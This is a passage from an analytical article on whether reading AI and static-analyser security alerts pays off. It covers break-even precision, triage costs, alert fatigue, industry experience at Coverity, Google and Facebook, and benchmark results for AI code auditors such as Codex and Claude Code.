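| Elastic | 30 to 60 minutes | $37.50 to $75 | 1.9% to 3.8% |
| Stenberg, taking one working day | 8 hours | $600 | 30% |

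These estimates cover different jobs. A Tencent developer decides whether a pointer can be null in code from the company's own repository. A curl maintainer decides whether the chain of events a stranger describes could happen, whether the documentation rules it out, and whether it deserves a CVE number. An AI auditor's reports are more like the ones curl receives. Stenberg adds that better reports take more time, because a maintainer can quickly dismiss a report that cites an invented function but has to think hard about a plausible argument. So as an AI auditor's precision improves, its reports may also take longer to check, which would raise the precision it needs to break even.

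Despite the last row, reports with a precision below 30% may still be worth reading, because a serious flaw in curl, which has thirty billion installations, could cost its users far more than $2,000. However, the maintainers would spend their own time reading the reports, mostly for the users' benefit.

### A $315 scan and a $128,000 reading list

The best-known price comparison is in Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners*. Contrast sells tools that watch programs while they run, so it has an interest in making source-code scans look expensive. It ran a simple scan with the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a business application of 1.8 million lines that had been through years of security testing. The scan took seven hours, cost $315 in model fees and returned 3,560 findings, about 1,000 of them rated high severity. At half an hour per finding and $72 an hour, checking each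 one would cost $36, compared with about 9 cents to produce it, and checking them all would cost about $128,000.

The $128,000 is an estimate, because nobody at Contrast read all 3,560 findings. The article doesn't give the scan's precision, though it describes the vast majority of findings as noise and shows two "critical" SQL injections that were both false. A list that is mostly noise can still be worth reading. With V at $2,000, break-even on Contrast's figures is 1.8%, or 64 real flaws among the 3,560. If the list held 100 flaws of that value, reading it would cost $128,000 and return $200,000, even though 97% of the alerts were false. If it held 30, the team would lose more than half its money. The article doesn't include enough data to determine which case applies.

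Contrast also tried to buy better alerts. It gave each class of vulnerability its own specialised agent, which traced data through the program. Contrast stopped this scan early to save money and estimated from the partial results that a full one would cost $43,000 to $107,000 in model fees, and $65,000 to $150,000 with triage included. At those prices the scan itself needs a place in the formula. If a scan costs S and returns n alerts, the whole exercise pays when

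p > c/V + S/(n·V)

The second term is negligible for the $315 scan. It is the larger term for the agents, because the model fees alone exceed what Contrast expected to spend on triage labour.

On a second application, of 50,000 lines, all three of Contrast's methods ran to the end. Adding $36 of triage per finding to the model fees gives these totals:

| Method | Findings | Model fees | Triage at $36 each | Total |
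|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple scan | 36 | $3 | $1,296 | $1,299 |
| Specialised agents | 8 | $50 | $288 | $338 |
| Claude Security, a commercial scanner | 19 | $236 | $684 | $920 |

The scan with the lowest fee is the most expensive once the cost of reading its findings is included. It also missed the two clearest real flaws in the test, which both let users access things without permission, while the other two methods found both. Paying more for the scan was worth it here, but two flaws are a small sample, and Contrast expects the fees to grow faster than the code does.

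Pesoli and colleagues build the same costs into a general formula, which divides the cost of generating and validating candidates by the number that turn out to be real. Their main example is a scan of the Firefox browser by Claude Opus 4.6, which led to 112 reports. Mozilla, the browser's developer, accepted 22 of them as vulnerabilities. The public accounts don't give the hours spent on checking. If each report took an expert half an hour to two hours, at $100 to $250 an hour, checking would have cost $5,600 to $56,000, or $255 to $2,545 per accepted vulnerability. Scanning can cost a similar amount. Anthropic spent under $20,000 on a thousand runs of its Mythos Preview model that turned up "several dozen" findings. Pesoli and colleagues take that to mean 24 to 48, so each finding cost at most $417 to $833 in model fees, before any checking.

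### Why teams turn down alerts that would pay

Teams tolerate fewer false alerts than these calculations would justify. CodeSecure reports that users will almost always choose a tool that finds 40 real defects with 10 false positives over one that finds 50 real defects with 50 false positives. Of the second tool's 50 extra alerts, 10 are real, a precision of 20%, which is about ten times the break-even figure for the imaginary project. At ten minutes each, the extra alerts would cost $625 to read, and at $2,000 each, the extra defects would be worth $20,000.

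One explanation is that people dislike false alerts more than they should, because the wasted time is certain and immediate while the avoided incident might never have happened anyway. But there are also sound reasons to refuse.

The formula assumes that a team can buy another hour of triage for $75 whenever an alert is worth reading, but most teams can't. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo et al., 2026) cites a survey in which 67% of organisations reported a shortage of security staff. The load can also grow faster than a team can hire. Elastic received over 1,390 bounty reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. Triaging them at 30 to 60 minutes each would take 695 to 1,390 hours, and one full-time engineer works about 1,000 hours in six months.

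In the imaginary project, the 216 alerts take 108 hours. If the team has less time than that, it finds fewer flaws, unless the tool puts the same 16 flaws in a shorter list:

| Hours available | Alerts the team can read | Flaws found at 7.4% precision | Precision needed to find all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 216 | 16 | 7.4% |
| 40 | 80 | 5.9 | 20% |
| 20 | 40 | 3.0 | 40% |
| 8 | 16 | 1.2 | 100% |

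A team with 20 hours would need the tool to raise at most 24 false alerts instead of 200, which means a false positive rate of 0.12% instead of 1%.

The engineers could also spend those 20 hours on other work. If their time is already full, the cost of reading an alert is the value of what they would otherwise have done in that half hour, and their wage doesn't matter because the company pays it either way. Suppose the team has another tool with a precision of 25% and more alerts than it can read. An hour spent on those alerts yields half a flaw, worth $1,000, while an hour spent on the imaginary tool's alerts yields $296. The imaginary tool's alerts would be worth reading only if its precision reached 25%, even though its break-even precision based on wages is still 1.9%. The same applies to other work, such as reviewing new code or installing overdue updates. If that work is worth more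 than $296 an hour, the team is right to leave the 216 alerts unread.

Flaws also differ in value, which makes the problem worse. If one of the 16 flaws is worth $32,000 and the other 15 are worth nothing, the total is the same as before. But a team that reads 40 alerts in random order has less than a one-in-five chance of reaching the one that matters, and most of the flaws it confirms will seem pointless. *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop whose participants, mostly researchers and developers, described the volume of findings as overwhelming when nothing groups or ranks them. The most experienced of the six participants who answered a survey said the motivation to start on a thousand findings is often missing.

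Ranking the alerts helps a team with few hours more than a team with many. In *Actionable Warning Is Not Enough* (2025), the top 5% of a ranked list of static-analysis warnings contained more than half of the likely bugs, and project developers confirmed 27 of the 60 top-ranked warnings that the researchers submitted. If a ranking worked that well on the imaginary project, the first 11 alerts would hold 8 of the 16 flaws. A team would find $16,000 worth of flaws in five and a half hours, then need another 102 hours to find the other half in the remaining 205 alerts. Those alerts would still have a precision of 3.9%, twice the break-even figure, but the team would find only about $156 worth of flaws per hour, and many teams would have more valuable work to do.

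### Anderson's model

The formula p > c/V also assumes that whoever reads a correct alert recognises it as correct. Paul Anderson dropped that assumption in the CodeSecure paper, which first appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in 2012. Anderson measures a tool's effectiveness by the number of real defects that it finds and that people also recognise as real:

effectiveness = N × R × f(P)

N is the number of defects that nothing else would catch, R is recall, and f(P) is the chance that a person recognises a real alert when the tool's precision is P. f(P) rises with P because someone who has dismissed false alerts all day gets worse at spotting a real one. Anderson considers a linear and a cubic form of f.

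Anderson then compares three hypothetical tools on a program with 100 such defects. Each tool costs $20,000, reading a warning takes ten minutes, and the wage, repair times and incident costs are those given above. A recognised defect is therefore worth $3,200: $2,000 of expected loss avoided, plus $1,500 for the late repair, less $300 for the early one. With the simplest linear function, f(P) = P, the results are:

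| | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 60% | 30% | 95% |
| Precision | 50% | 80% | 10% |
| Alerts | 120 | about 38 | 950 |
| Real defects reported | 60 | 30 | 95 |
| Real defects recognised | 30 | 24 | 9.5 |
| Cost of tool and triage | $21,500 | $20,500 | $31,900 |
| Value of recognised defects | $96,000 | $76,800 | $30,400 |
| Net gain | $74,500 | $56,300 | −$1,500 |

Anderson's own cost comparison uses the cubic function and gives the same result. Tool A is the most valuable, although it scores best on neither measure, and tool C falls slightly below break-even despite finding nearly everything.

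Tool C loses money because its readers dismiss more than 85 of the 95 real defects they look at. Triaging its 950 alerts costs under $12,000, and its precision of 10% is about 25 times the 0.4% that c/V gives for these inputs. If people recognised every real alert, tool C would be the best of the three, with a net gain of about $272,000. Anderson concludes that triage labour is a minor cost next to incidents, and that the number of defects people find and recognise is a good proxy for a tool's overall value. The ranking of the tools hardly changes with the assumed incident costs, as long as an incident costs more than fixing the defects the tool finds. Otherwise, the cheapest policy is to use no tool.

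The model needs recall, which nobody knows for real code, but a comparison of two tools doesn't. N × R is the number of real defects a tool reports, so a team can run both tools on the same program, count the true and false alerts from each, and multiply the true ones by f(P). GrammaTech's *The Economics of Static Analysis Tool Usage*, a shorter version of the paper, recommends doing this on one's own code, since no program is typical. Careful reviewers need to do the counting, because tired ones will miss some of the real alerts and make the worse tool look even worse than it is.

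If the break-even formula includes Anderson's f, an alert is worth p·f(p)·V on average, and with f(p) = p reading pays only when p² exceeds c/V. For the imaginary project, this raises the break-even precision from 1.9% to 13.7%, so the tool with 7.4% precision no longer reaches it. That tool's readers would do $8,100 of work and recognise about one of the 16 real flaws, worth roughly $2,400. The 13.7% depends on the assumption that f(p) = p, but the gap between the two thresholds is large enough that readers' accuracy can matter more than their wages.

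## How alert fatigue hides real flaws

Reading the imaginary project's 216 alerts costs $8,100, and the 16 real flaws among them are worth $32,000. The reading therefore pays for itself only if people recognise at least five of those flaws. Under Anderson's simplest assumption, that people recognise a share of the real flaws equal to the tool's precision, they would recognise about one. Studies of how people handle rare and unreliable signals suggest that they do better than that, as long as they keep reading.

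Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore or misjudge alerts after seeing many useless ones. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, a study of hospital software that warns doctors about drugs, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) point out that the term is vague. They separate overload, caused by the amount and difficulty of the work, from desensitisation, caused by seeing the same alert repeatedly. For code alerts, it also helps to distinguish readers who choose to spend little time on an alert from those who try to read it properly but miss the flaw. Better precision should help in both cases, but readers who have stopped reading alerts miss far more flaws.

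### Deciding that an alert isn't worth the time

An alert from a source that is usually wrong deserves less belief than the same alert from a reliable source. Suppose an engineer spends five minutes on an alert and finds evidence that is five times as likely if the flaw is real as if it isn't. The alert then has an 83% chance of being real if half of the tool's alerts are real, but a 29% chance if 7.4% are. An engineer who confirms only alerts that are more likely real than not would confirm this one from the first tool and dismiss it from the second, after seeing the same code.

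The 29% estimate that the alert is real is correct, but dismissing the alert at that point is a mistake, because a 29% chance of a $2,000 flaw is worth about $570 and another half hour of reading costs $37.50. It is rational to discount alerts from an unreliable source, as long as the reader doesn't treat a probably false alert as certainly false.

Giving up on the whole list costs more. Suppose the engineer reads the alerts in random order and stops after ten false ones in a row. At 7.4% precision, the engineer reads about 16 alerts on average and finds 1.2 real flaws before stopping. The work makes a profit of about $1,700, so nobody has a reason to question the decision to stop, yet nearly 15 of the 16 real flaws remain in the code. At 50% precision, the same engineer would almost never see ten false alerts in a row, and so would almost always finish the list.

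Coverity, a company that sells a static analyser, found that some customers gave up even sooner, tending to dismiss the product if roughly the first three alerts were false. On the imaginary project, the first three alerts would all be false 79% of the time, compared with less than 1% at a precision of 80%. Listing a few real flaws first can therefore keep someone reading.

### Missing what is rare

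People are also more likely to miss something they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In visual-search experiments, participants look at a series of pictures and say whether each contains a target. When Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of pictures with a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

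*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether radiologists at work miss more cancers when cancers are rare. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a hospital. This raised the share of cancers in that workload only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one session of about three hours, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic, and at least one of them found each of the other eight.

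The two readings differed in more than the share of cancers. In the second, the radiologists also knew that they were in a study and that no patient's treatment depended on them. They did better in that reading, even though one would expect those conditions to make them less careful. Evans and colleagues attribute the result mainly to a shift in how much evidence a person needs before calling something a target. False alarms were also less common in the clinic (20% against 27%), which fits that explanation, although the difference was not statistically significant. So part of the low-prevalence effect resembles discounting, though it is not deliberate.

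Another part may be a failure of attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search 1,420 screens for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared on 10% of screens for one group and 50% for the other. After one in four screens, the program asked whether the person had been thinking about the search or something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most of the team's statistical models, mind wandering accounted for the errors better than the target's rarity did. The team still concludes that rarity has some effect of its own. The findings also call for caution because the team measured mind wandering but didn't control it. On screens without a target, which made up 90% of the rare-target group's work, that group's minds didn't clearly wander more than the other's.

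These results can be applied to the imaginary project, where 7.4% of alerts are real, a share close to the 10% in the letter search. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets when these appear 10% of the time or less. With everything else unchanged, the project's gain would be:

| Share of real flaws recognised | Basis | Flaws recognised (of 16) | Net gain |
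|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Perfect readers | 16 | $23,900 |
| 88% | Radiologists, half the cases cancers | 14.1 | $20,100 |
| 70% | Radiologists, about 1% cancers | 11.2 | $14,300 |
| 60% | Untrained people, if they miss 40% of rare targets | 9.6 | $11,100 |
| 25% | Break-even | 4.1 | $0 |
| 7.4% | Anderson's simplest assumption | 1.2 | −$5,700 |

With lapses of this size, the team would miss between 12% and 40% of the flaws, and the reading would still be well worth doing. The project would lose money only if its readers missed three quarters of the flaws. The same paper mentions miss rates of up to 95% among airport baggage screeners, but that figure comes from undercover testers who were trying to get weapons past them. A more serious doubt is whether searching a picture for a few seconds resembles reading code for half an hour. A code reader who loses concentration for a moment can reread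 a function, but concentrating for that long is also tiring.

Lapses also make the tool look less precise than it is. Readers who recognise 9.6 of the 16 real flaws among 216 alerts will conclude that precision is 4.4%, not 7.4%, which gives them more reason to discount the next alert.

### What programmers did with Coverity's alerts

By 2010, Coverity had found that its customers started ignoring its tool when more than about 30% of alerts were false. Their distrust then led them to label complicated real bugs as false, which reduced their trust further. Correct alerts could start the same decline if users didn't understand them. In one case, the analyser reported that a program wrote past the end of an array, and the programmer wrongly insisted that C allows writing one element beyond the end.

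Coverity aimed to keep false alerts below 20% for its established checks, and it usually chose raising fewer false alerts over finding more bugs. It also dropped checks whose alerts were hard to explain. For years it didn't report concurrency errors, which are faults in how parts of a program running at the same time share data, mainly because many users couldn't follow the explanations. Such decisions hide flaws that don't appear in any triage record, because the tool never raises an alert for them.

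In *Linux Kernel Developer Responses to Static Analysis Bug Reports*, Guo and Engler followed 2,125 Coverity alerts on the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system from February 2006 to December 2007. Developers triaged 61% of them, meaning that they marked the alert as a true bug, a false positive or unsure. The type of check was a better predictor of whether an alert would be triaged than the age or size of the file or the part of the kernel, and developers tended to avoid the types that were often wrong.

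Developers became less likely to triage alerts from the two checks with the most false positives. They triaged 72% of the alerts from each in the first scan, but 37% from one and 41% from the other in the 76 later scans. The rate for all checks together fell only from 63% to 59%. The check that fell to 41% looks for code that uses memory after the program has released it, a bug that attackers often exploit. Developers left well over half of its later alerts untriaged, and although some were surely false, they didn't check which.

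Within a single file the effect was smaller. Developers triaged 67% of a file's new alerts if they had marked an alert in the previous scan as a true bug and 56% if they had marked one as a false positive, compared with 50% if nobody had triaged anything in that scan. Even a false-positive verdict suggests that somebody looks after the file, so these percentages reflect both distrust of the tool and interest in the code. Only four developers answered the team's questionnaire, but they did describe distrust. One had skipped alerts that looked false without knowing the code well enough to be sure.

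Leaving alerts for later made them harder to settle. Developers marked 54% of alerts as unsure when they triaged them after more than a year, compared with 17% when they triaged them sooner. This is probably partly because they put off the difficult alerts.

A later study by Imtiaz, Murphy and Williams, *How Do Developers Act on Static Analysis Alerts?*, shows that triage records provide little information about unread alerts. It examined 39,495 Coverity alerts from Linux, Firefox and three other open-source projects, all of which had used the tool for at least five years. The share of alerts that led to a code change ranged from 27.4% to 49.5% across the projects, with a median of 36.7%. These figures may be a little high, because the study counted an alert as fixed if someone had changed the file around the time the alert disappeared.

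The Linux record doesn't show how many of the other 63% were false. Of 17,133 alerts, developers had marked 738 as false positives and 781 as correct descriptions of intentional code. Another 4,530 were still open after more than the median fix time, and 3,903 had disappeared for reasons the team couldn't determine. Nobody knows how many of those 8,433 alerts pointed to real bugs.

Fixes changed a median of four lines, but the median project took 96 days to make one. Alerts that Coverity rated high-severity generally weren't fixed faster. In Linux, they stayed in the code for a median of 217 days before the fix, compared with 206 for low-severity alerts. Only Kodi, a home media player, fixed high-severity alerts significantly faster, with a median of 2 days compared with 416 for low-severity ones. Coverity assigns severity by type of bug, so developers may have had good reason to ignore the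 rating on a particular alert.

*Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?*, by Johnson, Song and colleagues, reports 40-to-60-minute interviews with 20 developers, most of them from one large company. All 20 thought the tools were useful in principle. But 14 complained about how the tools present their output, and 19 said the results give too little information to judge what the problem is, why it matters and what to do instead. Some said they would mind false alerts and long lists less if the presentation were better. These are opinions from a small group, and the study didn't test whether better explanations would help people recognise more real bugs. But they fit Coverity's experience that alerts people can't understand end up counted as false.

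### Google's rule of ten percent

Google tried three times to get its programmers to use the Java analyser FindBugs, and *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes how each attempt failed. In 2006 the tool ran every night over the whole codebase and put its findings on a web page. It found hundreds of bugs, but few people visited the page, because it wasn't part of their usual work and mixed new alerts with old ones. Next, a small team triaged new alerts by hand and filed bug reports, which led to the review week of 2009 described above, but the manual work took too much labour to continue.

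Google's third attempt to use FindBugs posted alerts as comments when a programmer submitted a change for review. Google ended it in 2011, partly because users had lost confidence in the tool after seeing too many effective false positives, which are alerts that nobody acts on. Users could also hide alerts individually, so colleagues saw different results for the same code. *Tricorder*, by Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, reports that by 2014 only 35 developers at Google still ran FindBugs from the command line, 20 of them just once.

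Tricorder, the system with the "Please fix" and "Not useful" buttons, replaced these attempts. In 2015 the team enforced its 10% limit more gently than it did by 2018. An analyser at 10% or more went on probation, and its author had to show progress. The team might switch an analyser off at once only if its rate was above 25%, and in practice it usually worked with the author first. In late 2014 the rate across all analysers was around 5%.

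One of Tricorder's developers chose the 10% limit somewhat arbitrarily, and Google kept it because developers seemed satisfied at that level. Sadowski and colleagues say it matches Coverity's limit, but Coverity gave its own limit as 20%. The clicks also cover only a small part of the output. On an average day, the system produced about 93,000 findings and received 716 "Please fix" clicks and 48 "Not useful" clicks. Most of the findings were on lines that the programmer hadn't changed, so the review page didn't show them.

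A tool that everyone has muted may look acceptable to its owners because few people complain about it. Google at first let programmers suppress individual analysers, and web developers hid an HTML checker that was nearly always wrong. Its owners heard few complaints until Google removed the personal settings. Complaints then arrived, and the company switched the checker off.

Google's 10% limit on false positives is very strict for finding vulnerabilities. It requires a precision of roughly 90%, whereas the hypothetical tool breaks even at 1.9% if people recognise the real flaws it finds. The limit makes more sense as protection for the other analysers, because a programmer who meets a bad alert may stop reading good ones from the same system. A calculation for the bad analyser alone leaves out that loss.

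### The same analyser at two moments

Whether developers act on an alert can depend heavily on when they see it. Facebook first ran *Infer*, its analyser for mobile apps and other code, once a night over the whole Android codebase. The Infer team read the results and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. The team believed that fewer than 20% of its alerts were false, but almost nobody acted on them. When Facebook had Infer comment on each change during code review, developers fixed more than 70% of the reported issues. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) states that the analysis and its share of false positives were the same in both cases.

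The developers said that during review they are already thinking about the code, so they don't have to switch from another problem. They also said that an alert about a change reaches the person who wrote it, whereas an alert about old code may concern the work of someone who has left. The survivor effect that Google described may also have contributed, since the nightly scan covered code that had already passed testing. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate timing, and 20 to 30 issues is a small sample, but a difference between nearly zero and 70% is too large to be due to chance.

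High precision isn't enough to get alerts read. If four alerts in five are correct and nobody acts on them, the tool has improved nothing. Facebook, however, tolerates more false positives in security alerts, because a missed flaw can expose users' data. Its analyser Zoncolan looks for security and privacy flaws across the whole codebase, and security engineers search and triage the results outside code review. People act on more than 80% of Zoncolan's reports, and it has caught 43.3% of the severe security bugs Facebook has detected. So a long list of alerts about old code can work if it is somebody's job to read it.

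### People who read through the noise

Some users tolerate noisy tools. In *Rising Tolerance For Static Analysis False Positives?*, O'Callahan (2017) recalls being taught as a graduate student that nobody would use an analyser that was often wrong, but reports later meeting projects whose members worked through large numbers of alerts, many of them false, in case some were real. One developer described an extremely expensive tool that missed obvious bugs and flagged sound code apparently at random, but considered it worth the money if it caught bugs that people had overlooked.

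This is a short blog post with a few anecdotes, and O'Callahan doesn't know why attitudes had changed. But the break-even arithmetic supports those developers, and the limits set by Coverity and Google reflect what a general audience will tolerate more than what is worthwhile. The objection is weaker on recognition, because people who keep reading may still miss a share of the real flaws, as the radiologists did, and can't know how many they dismissed. Those still willing to read through the noise in 2017 were also the ones who hadn't given up, so they are weak evidence about the typical user.

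### From short warnings to long AI reports

None of these studies involved reports written by a language model, so applying them to AI auditors takes some inference. The effect of rarity probably carries over, because it depends on how seldom the reader meets a real target. But most of the AI findings that curl's maintainers read in November 2026 were real bugs that weren't vulnerabilities. Readers of such a list are at more risk of answering "just a bug" out of habit than of no longer believing the reports. Curl's maintainers hadn't fallen into that habit in September, when they confirmed a severe flaw within hours.

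Discounting a tool's reports may do more damage with AI auditors than with rule-based tools. Linux developers could avoid the two worst Coverity checks and keep reading the others, and Google can switch off one analyser at a time. An AI auditor has no fixed list of checks, so readers are likely to trust or distrust it as a whole. A project could regain some of that control by recording verdicts for each kind of flaw and each part of the code, then ranking reports lower in categories with many false positives.

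Better explanations should help, since 19 of the 20 developers in the 2013 interviews wanted to know what was wrong and why. A model can describe a concurrency error step by step, answer questions about it and sometimes supply a script that triggers it, so it may become practical to report classes of flaw that Coverity gave up reporting. But its explanations of false findings are just as fluent, and curl's maintainers have found that plausible reports take the longest to check. A persuasive report also makes readers more likely to accept a false finding, and perhaps a harmful patch with it.

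Many AI audits also deliver findings in the way that worked worst at Facebook, as a batch about code already in use. Similarly, in the Linux study, developers triaged 71% of alerts in files less than two years old and 54% in older ones. Security findings have an advantage over those alerts, because the flaws are worth more and some programmes pay specialists to read the findings.

A team could measure how many real flaws its readers recognise. Evans and colleagues suggest inserting known cases into the normal workload to routinely check radiologists, and the same method would work for triage. The team would mix reports of old, confirmed vulnerabilities, generated from versions of the code that still had them, into its readers' queue and count how many they dismissed. It would have to add them slowly, because ten planted reports among the imaginary project's 216 alerts would raise the precision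 from 7.4% to 11.5%, and the readers might pay more attention as a result. At the project's costs, the team would lose money on readers who dismissed more than three quarters of the planted flaws.

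## Precision and recall in controlled tests of AI auditors

Old code with a known flaw can test an AI auditor as well as its readers.

*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025), by the security researcher Sean Heelan, describes an early test of whether OpenAI's o3 model could find a vulnerability that Heelan had already found by hand. The flaw was in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. It was a use-after-free, meaning that the program keeps using memory after releasing it.

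Heelan gave o3 3,300 lines of ksmbd, enough to understand the flaw, and a description of what ksmbd does and which attackers it must withstand. He asked only for use-after-free flaws and told o3 to report nothing rather than risk a false alarm. o3 had no tools and couldn't open other files. In 100 runs it found the flaw 8 times, reported no bug 66 times and raised 28 false alarms. These counts add up to 102, so either some runs produced two reports or one count is slightly off. Precision was about 22%, and recall was 8% per run. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none.

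Repeated runs make up for low recall. At 8% per run, 28 runs have a 90% chance of finding the flaw at least once, and they would raise about eight false alarms. When Heelan supplied about 12,000 lines, covering all of ksmbd's commands instead of one, o3 found the flaw in only 1 of 100 runs. At that rate, reaching a 90% chance would take about 230 runs.

The longer input did turn up a vulnerability that Heelan hadn't known about, in the logoff code. Heelan put the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50, a precision of roughly 2%. That is close to the imaginary project's break-even, but a flaw that lets an attacker on the network corrupt the kernel's memory is probably worth far more than $2,000. Heelan also learned from the new report that the fix proposed for the original flaw was incomplete. Some of o3's earlier reports had avoided that mistake, but Heelan doubted that anyone would have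 read such a noisy list closely enough to notice.

### Eleven tools and 265 known flaws

Heelan had already narrowed the search to one component and one type of flaw. Li and colleagues tested the harder task of auditing a whole project, where the auditor must also find the right code to read. They used 265 known vulnerabilities, 110 in C and C++ and 155 in Java. The C and C++ flaws are memory leaks, uses of freed memory and uses of null pointers. The Java flaws are resource leaks and four kinds of flaw in which outside text reaches a file path, a command, a web page or code that the program runs.

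The team compared two general coding agents, five research tools and four rule-based analysers. The agents were OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The research tools use a language model within a fixed analysis procedure, and the team ran each with its original model and with GPT-5.4. Adding up the counts for each type of flaw gives these results:

| Tool | Known C/C++ flaws found | Precision | Known Java flaws found | Precision |
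|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 66 of 110 (60%) | 40% | 99 of 155 (64%) | 52% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 65 of 110 (59%) | 27% | 127 of 155 (82%) | 33% |
| CodeQL (rules) | 15 of 110 (14%) | 1.3% | 22 of 155 (14%) | 10% |
| SpotBugs (rules) | not tested | | 23 of 155 (15%) | 2.4% |
| Semgrep (rules) | 0 of 110 | 0% | 7 of 105 (7%) | 0.3% |
| RepoAudit (research), GPT-5.4 | 2 of 110 (2%) | 2.6% | not tested | |
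| IRIS (research), GPT-5.4 | not tested | | 33 of 105 (31%) | 7.4% |
| INFERROI (research), GPT-5.4 | not tested | | 33 of 50 (66%) | 20% |

The agents did much better than the rule-based tools on both precision and recall. The research tools did well only in some cases, and a better model didn't fix their weaknesses. With GPT-5.4, RepoAudit found 2 flaws, while Codex found 66. IRIS found fewer Java flaws with GPT-5.4 than with GPT-4 (33 against 43), although it also raised far fewer alerts (443 against 801). Li and colleagues conclude that the research tools' fixed procedures limit the models.

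These recall figures may be too high, because a tool got credit for reporting the vulnerable place in the code even if its explanation was wrong. Training data may also inflate them, although the team read the agents' session logs and found no explicit reliance on prior knowledge of the flaws. Each configuration ran only once, so the table doesn't show how much results vary between runs.

### Functions that the agents didn't look for

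Codex missed 44 of the C and C++ flaws and Claude Code missed 45. Li and colleagues attribute 40 of each agent's misses to not recognising that a function mattered or not examining every place that calls it. In one case, a Linux function allocated memory by calling `nlmsg_new`, a kernel-specific helper, and then returned early without releasing the memory. Both agents searched the file, which has more than 17,000 lines, for functions that allocate memory, but neither picked out `nlmsg_new`. The missed flaws tended to be in larger files, which fits Heelan's result with the longer input.

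The team then repeated the search for memory leaks after giving four of the tools a list of each project's functions for allocating and releasing memory:

| Tool | Leaks found without the list (of 50) | Leaks found with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 40 (80%) | 48 (96%) |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 34 (68%) | 45 (90%) |
| CodeQL | 3 (6%) | 28 (56%) |
| RepoAudit, GPT-5.4 | 0 | 24 (48%) |

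The lists were complete, so these figures are an upper limit on the benefit of providing them, and they don't measure any effect on the number of false alarms. But maintainers already know which functions allocate memory in their project, so writing them down once seems to be a low-effort way to raise recall. It helps rule-based tools even more than agents.

### Nine per cent of twenty-two alerts

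Li and colleagues also ran the tools on recent versions of 24 live projects or parts of projects, 9 in C and C++ and 15 in Java. They looked for one type of flaw in each and sorted up to 300 alerts per tool and project into real and false:

| Tool | C/C++ alerts | False discovery rate | Java alerts | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 22 | 9% | 22 | 32% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 54 | 74% | 77 | 82% |
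| CodeQL | 6,774 | 86% | 100 | 77% |
| RepoAudit, GPT-5.4 | 453 | 95% | not tested | |
| IRIS, GPT-5.4 | not tested | | 268 | 79% |

Codex's 9% is based on only 2 false alerts among 22. If those 22 were a random sample of what Codex reports on such code, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 29%. A gap as large as the one between its C/C++ and Java results would arise by chance about one time in eight. Pooling the two languages gives 9 false alerts among 44, or 20%, which is a safer figure to quote. Claude Code's pooled rate is 79%, or 103 false alerts among 131.

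Claude Code found more of the known Java flaws, but on the live projects Codex reported 35 real flaws to Claude Code's 28, with a third as many alerts. Li and colleagues say Claude Code tended to report suspicious code before checking whether bad data could reach it.

Codex reported nothing in 6 of the 24 projects, so it may have missed flaws there. In gpac, a multimedia toolkit, it raised four alerts, all real. CodeQL raised 6,345 alerts in gpac, and the verdicts on a sample of 300 suggest that about 1,500 were real, though maintainers might dismiss most of these missing pointer checks as ordinary bugs. The sampling overstates CodeQL's false positive rate for C and C++, which would be about 77% rather than 86% if each project counted in proportion to its alerts.

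Codex judged which alerts were real, including its own. Its verdicts on its own alerts aren't independent evidence, because code that caused a false alert could also cause a wrong verdict. The team checked 621 of the verdicts by hand and found 94% correct. For each tool and project, they checked up to five alerts that Codex had judged real and up to five that it had judged false. Codex never raised more than six alerts in a project, so the check must have covered most of its own. Even so, one wrong verdict among 22 would move the rate by almost five percentage points.

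### What causes the false alarms

To learn why tools raise false alarms, two of the researchers read 355 alerts by hand. This took more than 150 hours, or about 25 minutes per alert, close to the half-hour assumed in the calculations for the imaginary project. They listed the causes, and Codex then sorted all 5,896 false alarms from the live projects by main cause. The team checked 425 of these by hand and agreed with Codex on 88%.

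| Main cause of the false alarm | All tools | Claude Code | Codex | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool took a harmless place in the code for a dangerous one | 3,734 | 43 | 3 | 114 |
| It didn't follow the program into other functions or files | 861 | 20 | 0 | 252 |
| It overlooked a check or a clean-up step | 543 | 19 | 3 | 66 |
| It followed a route that the program's structure rules out | 401 | 15 | 2 | 110 |
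| It followed a route that the values involved rule out | 247 | 3 | 0 | 142 |
| Other | 110 | 3 | 1 | 20 |
| Total | 5,896 | 103 | 9 | 704 |

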